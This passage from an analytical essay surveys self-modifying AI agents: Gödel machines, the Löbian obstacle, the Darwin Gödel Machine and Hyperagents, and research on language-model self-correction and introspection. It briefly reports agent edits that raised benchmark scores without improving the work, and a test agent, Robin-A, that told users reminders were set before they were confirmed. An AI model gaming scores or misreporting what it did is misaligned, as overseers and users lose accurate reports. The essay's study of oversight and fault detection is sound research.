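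Suppose the delivery agent has 50,000 decisions left and has found a repair worth 3 units per decision. Its axioms imply that the searcher, if it keeps running, will find a replacement worth 5 units per decision after another 10,000 decisions. Waiting for the replacement is worth 5 × 40,000 = 200,000 units. A rewrite that installs the first repair and deletes the searcher is worth 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 units, so the agent rejects it. A rewrite that installs the repair and keeps the searcher is worth 3 × 10,000 + 5 × 40,000 = 230,000 units, so the agent accepts it.

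This is also Schmidhuber's answer to the regress of inspectors. The utility of a rewrite includes the effects of any later changes the new version makes to itself, so a single proof covers every level. The machine has no separate top level, because it can also rewrite its proof searcher.

But the axioms now go unchecked, as the top level did before. Suppose they state that travel time equals distance divided by speed limit. The machine could then prove that adding six minutes to bridge predictions makes deliveries slower. It could also prove that comparing predicted with actual times wastes computation, and delete that comparison, the only check that would have revealed the bias. The design also allows axioms that treat delays as uncertain, which would let the machine learn from its trips. Somebody still has to write them correctly, because a proof can't correct a false assumption about traffic.

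### Useful changes with no findable proof

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. He argues that nontrivial improvements can still be provable despite Rice's theorem, because the theorem covers infinite classes of programs and inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. That seems right, but finding the proofs remains a practical problem.

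He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, humans can't do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but can't prove beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel machines had no feasible implementation until agents built on large language models arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of these later systems, and it tests rewrites instead of proving their value.

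### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

Another obstacle arises even if individual changes have short proofs. Suppose the delivery agent acts only when its theory T, a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, proves that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster agent that uses the same rule and theory. The new agent will handle parcels that the old one has never seen, so the old one can't check each decision in advance. Instead, it has to show that the new agent's actions will be safe in general, because the new agent acts only on proofs in T and whatever T proves is true.

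T can't prove the second half of that argument. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P.

Write □P for "T proves P", and suppose that T proves □P → P. By the construction that produced β in the knower paradox, there is a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. T can verify its own proofs, so it proves □L as well. Together these give P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
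2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → P.
3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T therefore proves □L, and with step 2 it proves P.

If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T could do so for "0 = 1", and by these steps it would prove that 0 = 1. The old agent could still approve its successor's decisions one by one by finding every proof itself, but then it would not need a successor.

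In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky reports work with Marcello Herreshoff on this problem, which they call the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent will approve the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that when agents share the same axioms, trusting a successor means having a formal proof that its conclusions will be true.

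The old agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. If it believes T and also that everything T proves is true, it can vouch for an agent that uses T alone. But the successor lacks that extra assumption, so it can't vouch for another agent like itself. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions, each stating that everything the theory below it proves is true, can replace itself ten times this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but Yudkowsky describes the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

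Another partial answer uses probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its later self. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later giving that sentence a probability above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. This result is about the later self's beliefs and doesn't show that its actions will be good.

An engineer can also leave the part that approves changes permanently in place. The agent then never has to trust an equally strong successor, but it can't improve its standard for approving changes.

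The obstacle probably affects a Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs the new version will find later. A patch to the bridge formula may avoid it, because the searcher does much the same work whether or not the machine switches.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it requires no proof about the successor, but the evidence covers only the cases tested. Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied this method to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. Since the agent is also software, it can edit its own code. These edits change the tools and procedures around the language model, which stays fixed.

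The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent in an archive and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
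5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran the loop 80 times on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench uses problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The table shows the best agent's success rate.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
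|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Self-improvement helped, but a system whose editor never improved still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Keeping old versions made a larger difference. Two of the changes that led to the best agent initially lowered the SWE-bench score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. For a van in service, it makes sense to install only copies that do better and keep the others as starting points for later repairs.

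The edits were ones a programmer might make. One swapped a tool that overwrote whole files for one that changed a single passage. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best result. Some edits raised the score without improving the work.

The Polyglot results also show why held-out cases matter. The starting agent solved 14.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the loop and 14.2 per cent of the full set, so the two were about equally hard for it. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks and 16.5 on the full set, probably in part because the loop had selected agents that suited those 50 tasks.

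Repairs to the editor often failed. Only 51.3 per cent of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. When the starting agent made all the edits, the figure was 32.5 per cent. The loop can continue despite these failures because the archive keeps working versions where the editor cannot change them. It is also slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks.

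Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent. On Polyglot, the score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that the gains generalise across models.

The system is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this isn't always true. They therefore developed a measure based on how well an agent's descendants perform, so the search can favour an agent with modest ability if its descendants do well.

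### Hyperagents, which also edit the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed routine, written for coding, to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that routine editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify the whole program, including itself. They think that adding another system to improve a fixed meta agent would only move the limit to the added system.

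The design was tested on two jobs outside coding. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The design started with reward functions for walking, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of each version.

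| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The rise from zero on paper decisions overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system wasn't statistically significant. The results are good evidence that an editable improver can replace an engineer's adaptation, but weaker evidence that it does better.

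To separate skill at improvement from skill at the task, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from these two jobs to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the meta agent from changing. After 50 attempts, the best new task agent scored 0.630, compared with zero when they used the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave a gain of 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the repairs.

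But when the meta agent could change again and had 200 attempts, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience seems to speed up early repairs, but there is little evidence that it raises the final score.

The meta agents had written parts of an introspection module for themselves. One added a tracker that compares recent scores with older ones, and another feature stored conclusions for later use. According to an entry in this memory, one version judged papers correctly 63 per cent of the time but was too harsh. According to a later entry, a correction went too far, and the next version accepted 94 per cent of papers and judged only 52 per cent correctly.

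In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change how the system picked parents or scored agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed makes the system more stable and safer, but limits how far it can modify itself.

### VIGIL, a supervisor that proposes repairs

An engineer can reduce the risk further by not letting the module install its own repairs. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a separate program that reads another agent's log, diagnoses faults and proposes repairs. The program can rewrite one marked section of the prompt, the text that instructs the agent's language model, but it discards the change if a protected section differs by even one character. It suggests changes to the agent's code but does not edit the files.

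Each run follows fixed stages: reading the log, diagnosing faults, writing a new prompt, and proposing code. If the language model in charge calls a tool out of order, the program raises an error. The diagnosis uses fixed rules that label each event with an emotion, such as "relief" for a success or "anxiety" for a delay, and a strength between 0 and 1. These labels are only tags for sorting events, and their strength halves every 12 hours. A typical run covers 24 hours of events, which would be too short to detect the delivery agent's 1.2-minute bias.

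Cruz tested VIGIL on Robin-A, an artificial agent that sets reminders. Robin-A told the user that each reminder was set without waiting for the system behind it to confirm this. VIGIL proposed waiting for the confirmation, using one time standard throughout, and retrying failed calls. After these changes, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8.

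This shows that the parts work together, but it is a small test of the repair. Cruz reran Robin-A under identical conditions, so there were no held-out cases, and he had built Robin-A to test programs like VIGIL.

VIGIL's own diagnostic tool also failed during the first run, because one function passed another the same setting twice. VIGIL reported the exact error, suggested two ways to correct it and made a provisional diagnosis from the data it already had. Cruz calls this self-repair. VIGIL made the repair easier by locating the fault, but a person had to apply the correction before the full run could finish.

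### When repeated repair makes an agent worse

A repair that passes one test may still start a harmful sequence of changes. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), by a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes an example in clinical software. The group's system, Pythia, repeatedly revises the prompts that a language model uses to detect symptoms. The group tested it on shortness of breath (present in 23 per cent of cases), chest pain (12 per cent) and brain fog from long COVID (3 per cent).

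Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system detects, swung between 1.0 and 0 from one revision to the next. The swings were worse for rarer symptoms. At one point, the system for brain fog was 95 per cent accurate but detected no cases. In 1,000 records with 30 true cases, for example, such a system would miss all 30, raise 20 false alarms and classify the other 950 records correctly. Labelling every record negative would be more accurate, at 97 per cent.

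Small numbers of true cases may explain part of the instability. If a test set contains three true cases, changing the answer to one of them moves sensitivity by 33 percentage points, compared with about four points if it contains 23.

The group first tried a guiding agent that watched the process and redirected it when something went wrong. This made the swings larger. When the system missed too many cases, the guiding agent pushed it to detect more, and it then raised too many false alarms. The next correction went too far the other way. The same thing happens when Minsky's B-brain responds too strongly to an A-brain that is responding to it, so smaller corrections might have helped.

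A selector agent that chose the best revision after all of them were complete worked better. With this change, the system outscored word lists compiled by experts, by 331 per cent for brain fog and 7 per cent for chest pain. These comparisons show that the selected version was useful, but they don't measure how much the revisions improved on the original prompt.

MGH concludes that it is better to let a chaotic process run and pick the best outcome than to steer it. The evidence supports this for Pythia, but one guiding agent that overcorrects is a narrow basis for rejecting active correction in general. Selection is also limited to the versions that the process happens to produce, and the chosen version may have scored well by luck, so it needs a held-out test. The delivery agent can't stop working while it is being revised, so its module would have to revise copies while the current version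 keeps driving.

*Improving the Improver* (2026) proposes a way to keep active correction under control. Its system modifies a clinical agent that predicts disease stage and survival from medical reports and CT scans. The design draws on the PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The system similarly uses the agent's present mistakes, the evidence from earlier trials, and the likely response and risks of a change, which it assesses before and after testing. A separate judge decides whether to adopt the change. The system also keeps the evidence from rejected trials, so an earlier overcorrection can count against similar changes.

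## Which errors does self-inspection miss?

An introspection module is most likely to miss the errors it shares with the decision procedure. If an engineer builds both from the same assumptions, data or code, the module tends to approve the agent's mistakes, along with any repair that leaves them in place. For example, the delivery agent's module might check each prediction by recalculating it. If it divides the same distance by the same speed limit, it also gets 20 minutes for the bridge and misses the agent's failure to include the queue.

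### What a shared assumption costs

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 decisions are flawed and the module misses 20 per cent of them. Then 20 flawed decisions get through, or 2 per cent of the total. If shared assumptions raise the miss rate to 60 per cent, 60 get through, or 6 per cent of the total.

Even a good introspection module can miss most of an agent's flaws. Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, and half of them come from an assumption that the module shares. The module misses all 50 of those. If it catches 80 per cent of the other 50, it misses ten more, for a total of 60.

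An engineer might respond by adding more modules. The table shows how many of the 100 flawed decisions would get through, assuming each checker's misses are otherwise unrelated.

| Checkers | Flawed decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| One module that shares no assumptions with the agent | 20 |
| One module that shares the assumption | 60 |
| Two such modules | 52 |
| Ten such modules | 50 |
| One such module, plus a different checker that catches only half of all flaws | 30 |

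Any number of copies of the module can remove only the ten ordinary flaws. A mediocre checker that misses different flaws than the module does removes more.

The module's own results also hide the problem. It has caught 40 flaws, so an engineer who believes it catches 80 per cent of flaws will conclude that there were 50 and that 10 remain, when 60 actually remain.

### Faults that leave no mark in the trace

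Comparing predictions with a clock avoids the shared formula, but it reveals the error only if the clock counts the delay. If the van's computer measures journey time by adding up the time its wheels are turning, the trace omits the six minutes the van stands in the queue and shows 20 minutes predicted and 20 minutes driven. More trips wouldn't reveal the bias, because every recorded error would be zero, but a customer with a watch could detect it.

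Omissions are also hard to find. If the city opens a second bridge that isn't on the agent's map, the trace will list 40 candidates and a sensible choice among them, but it won't show that one is missing. Inspecting the code won't reveal the omission either, because the code works correctly on the map it has.

A trace can even contain a misleading explanation. For example, an agent might log "shortest predicted time" as the reason for every choice. When the bridge and the tunnel have equal predicted times, the agent takes the bridge because it comes first in the list. The logged reason is true of both routes, so it doesn't explain the choice. A module that relies on it will examine the time formula and ignore the order of the list.

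### How people misreport causes

People can be wrong about the causes of their choices in much the same way. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one.

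Knowing about a bias may not help someone find it in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, who named the "bias blind spot" in 2002, asked Stanford students to rate themselves against other students on various traits. Most rated themselves better than average. The students then read a description of this common bias, but only about a quarter of those who had shown it accepted that their ratings were too flattering. The rest thought their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Some may have been right, but it is unlikely that so many were.

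If the same is true of machines, a module needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account, as well as a list of known biases.

### Language models that miss their own errors

Researchers can test language models more directly by asking them to revise their answers without any new information. Recent results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports a case where revision raised the score of Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to reason step by step, from 74.00 to 78.32 on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations.

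*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a growing literature in which self-correction without outside feedback has limited success. It cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. If that holds for other agents, improving an agent's decision procedure could make its introspection module less effective. For example, if the number of flawed decisions fell from 100 to 50 but the module's catch rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the number of uncaught flaws would rise from 20 to 30.

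A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own reply states that 1 + 1 = 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user makes the mistake. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The blind spot is

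1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning, the rate of recovery from errors was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the model's own reply than when the identical error came from the user. With a drop of that size, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors would recover from about 28 per cent of the same errors in its own reply.

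Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers and rarely show someone noticing a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Models trained to reason step by step had a small or even negative blind spot, the latter meaning they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's.

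The 64.5 per cent figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise some of the others. Having a second copy of the same model check an answer removes one cause of the blind spot, but the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge.

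These results refine an earlier, more pessimistic finding. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

Finding a wrong answer is different from finding its cause. To test whether models can report causes, researchers use concept injection, a method from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). They record the internal activity that a word such as "ocean" produces in the model and subtract the average activity for other words. They then add the difference to the model's activity during a conversation and ask the model whether it detects anything. Because they know what they added, they can check the answer.

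The newest experiments include a clear case of a model failing to report a cause of its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a pattern that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain. The pattern need not involve any feeling, but it strongly affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the open model Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a pattern for sadness. Ferrara also injected the pain pattern while the model did neutral tasks and then asked what had changed, but the model never named pain in 2,880 trials.

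A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity just before the report could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so the information was present inside the model. Ferrara also tested whether the models failed because they were asked too late, by keeping the pattern active during the question and the answer. At roughly the strength used in the original research on the pain pattern, the models he tested named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

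Models do better when they only have to locate a change. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which position it was. Three small models were right in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, the researchers tested each model only on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so the figures probably overstate how well the models would locate other concepts.

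Zou and colleagues also found that some parts of the network affect whether the model reports a change, while others affect which position it names. Resetting the first group to its normal activity suppressed reports even when the second group still carried the position. An introspection module could likewise receive evidence of a fault without that evidence affecting its verdict.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with several kinds of internal change and measured how well their reports separated altered runs from sham runs, in which nothing had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the reports scored 0.5007. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident after a real change, and its confidence alone scored 0.647. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that models deny an injection even though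 the probabilities behind their answers show signs of it.

### Detection without diagnosis

Positive reports need checking too, because an injection may make a model more inclined to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared answers to a question about an injected thought with answers to a factual question whose correct answer was no. In small models, the injection pushed both answers towards yes by the same amount, and this shift explained all of the apparent detection. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model from Anthropic, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions.

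Another possibility is that models detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even with a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

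Wrong guesses are further evidence that detection and diagnosis are separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has happened in their thinking and then invent an explanation. Injection also led Qwen to make other false claims. In one setting, it reported a feeling of having hands in 29 per cent of trials, although it detected real injections more often than that.

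The strongest evidence for detection comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers suspected that training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Gemma 3 27B detected far more injections, with a modest rise in false alarms, after they removed a pattern of its activity associated with refusing requests. The table compares the main results. What counts as a hit differs between rows, and the rates for Lederman and Mahowald are for the part of the network where injection worked best.

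| Study and model | What counts as a hit | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, three small models | Naming the right position | 44–66% | 11–37% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Detecting an injection | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Detecting an injection | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Detecting an injection | 10.8% | 0% |
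| The same model without the refusal pattern | Detecting an injection | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Detecting an injection and naming the concept | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |

A model that raises no false alarms in 30 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent. Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 failed to detect the injected thought in about four trials out of five. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". If 10 per cent of an agent's decisions were flawed, a module that caught only 20 per cent of those flaws would reduce the share to 8 per cent.

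### When does a report count as introspective?

A correct report isn't necessarily based on self-inspection. A model can state that it is a language model because its training data described it that way. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes a stricter standard, "privileged, causal self-consistency", which has three parts:

- **Self-consistency.** The report accurately describes the system's behaviour or internal workings. If the delivery agent takes the bridge because it comes first in the list, the report has to mention the list.
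- **Causality.** A change in the behaviour changes the report, and a change in the report changes the behaviour. If an engineer reorders the list, the agent should report a different cause. If the engineer trains the agent to report that it ignores the order, it should start to ignore it.
- **Privileged access.** The system describes itself more accurately than another system could with the same computing resources and access to its inputs and outputs.

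The two-way link in the causality condition resembles the causal connection that Maes required of a self-description. Li accepts that engineers may be unable to enforce it for every kind of change.

Some results that look like introspection don't show privileged access. In one earlier test, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input text, and these did at least as well as the models. The labels reflected the meaning of the text, so predicting them didn't require access to the model's internal state.

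Concept injection passes that test because the added pattern isn't in the text. But Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own state. They point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever internal activity exceeds a threshold would often be right without monitoring the state in any richer sense. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on that change, doesn't rely on the model's earlier output and doesn't just put the injected concept into words.

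The dispute matters less for finding faults than for theories of mind. A threshold alarm is useful if it responds to real faults, just as Minsky's B-brain can stop a loop without information about the A-brain's task. But neither identifies the line of code to repair. The experiments suggest that certain models have some ability to detect changes, but there is much weaker evidence that models can diagnose those changes.

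Whether an agent has privileged access to its own decision procedure affects how an engineer should check it. If an outside checker can describe the agent as well as the agent can with the same resources, the outside checker is the better choice because it is less likely to share the agent's assumptions.

### Outside feedback and different checkers

Outside feedback is the most direct remedy for shared blind spots. For the delivery agent, this could be the time on each customer's receipt, recorded by the customer's phone, which would reveal the bridge queue even if the van's clock did not record it. If the company replaced missing receipts with times from the van, it would restore the shared error. Receipts, like traces, cover only the routes the van took.

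A checker built differently from the agent can catch errors before a customer complains. For the delivery agent, it could estimate journey times from road sensors instead of speed limits. Ferrara's experiments offer the clearest support for this approach in language models. In two of the models in his earlier study, a classifier that read internal activity detected changes with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, although the models' own reports were no better than guesses.

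But such a checker also depends on assumptions. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so somebody must already know what kind of fault to look for. Ferrara found a related limit when he trained models to report injected states. The models correctly named the pain pattern on every task held back from training, but when he tested them on states they hadn't been trained to report, they often reported nothing or named a similar state they had learned.

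### Planting faults to measure the miss rate

Engineers can plant known faults to test a repaired module, and also to estimate how many flaws any module misses, which its own results don't show. Suppose the engineer puts 50 flawed decisions into a copy of the delivery agent's log, and the module flags 20 of them. Its catch rate is about 40 per cent. If it has also flagged 40 real flaws, the best estimate is that the log contains 40 / 0.4 = 100 real flaws, 60 of which the module missed.

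With only 50 planted flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26 to 54 per cent, so between about 35 and 110 real flaws remain. Planting more flaws would narrow that range.

The log also needs sham cases, because a module that flags everything would find all 50 planted flaws. A module that flags 20 planted flaws and 18 of 50 sound decisions does little better than chance. Ferrara used two further controls that an engineer could copy. He compared each injection with random changes that disrupted the model's output by a similar amount, to see whether the model was merely detecting disruption. He also tested what the model could infer from its altered text alone. Similarly, if every planted entry in the delivery agent's log had today's date, the module could find them all without understanding any of the flaws.

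The hardest part is choosing the right kinds of faults to plant. If the engineer plants only arithmetic errors, the module will catch about 40 of the 50, and the engineer will again conclude that only ten real flaws remain. The test has to include faults in the assumptions the agent and the module share, but the engineer may share those assumptions too. Faults that customers have already exposed are a good source because they include some the module missed. The engineer should reserve some of them for the test.
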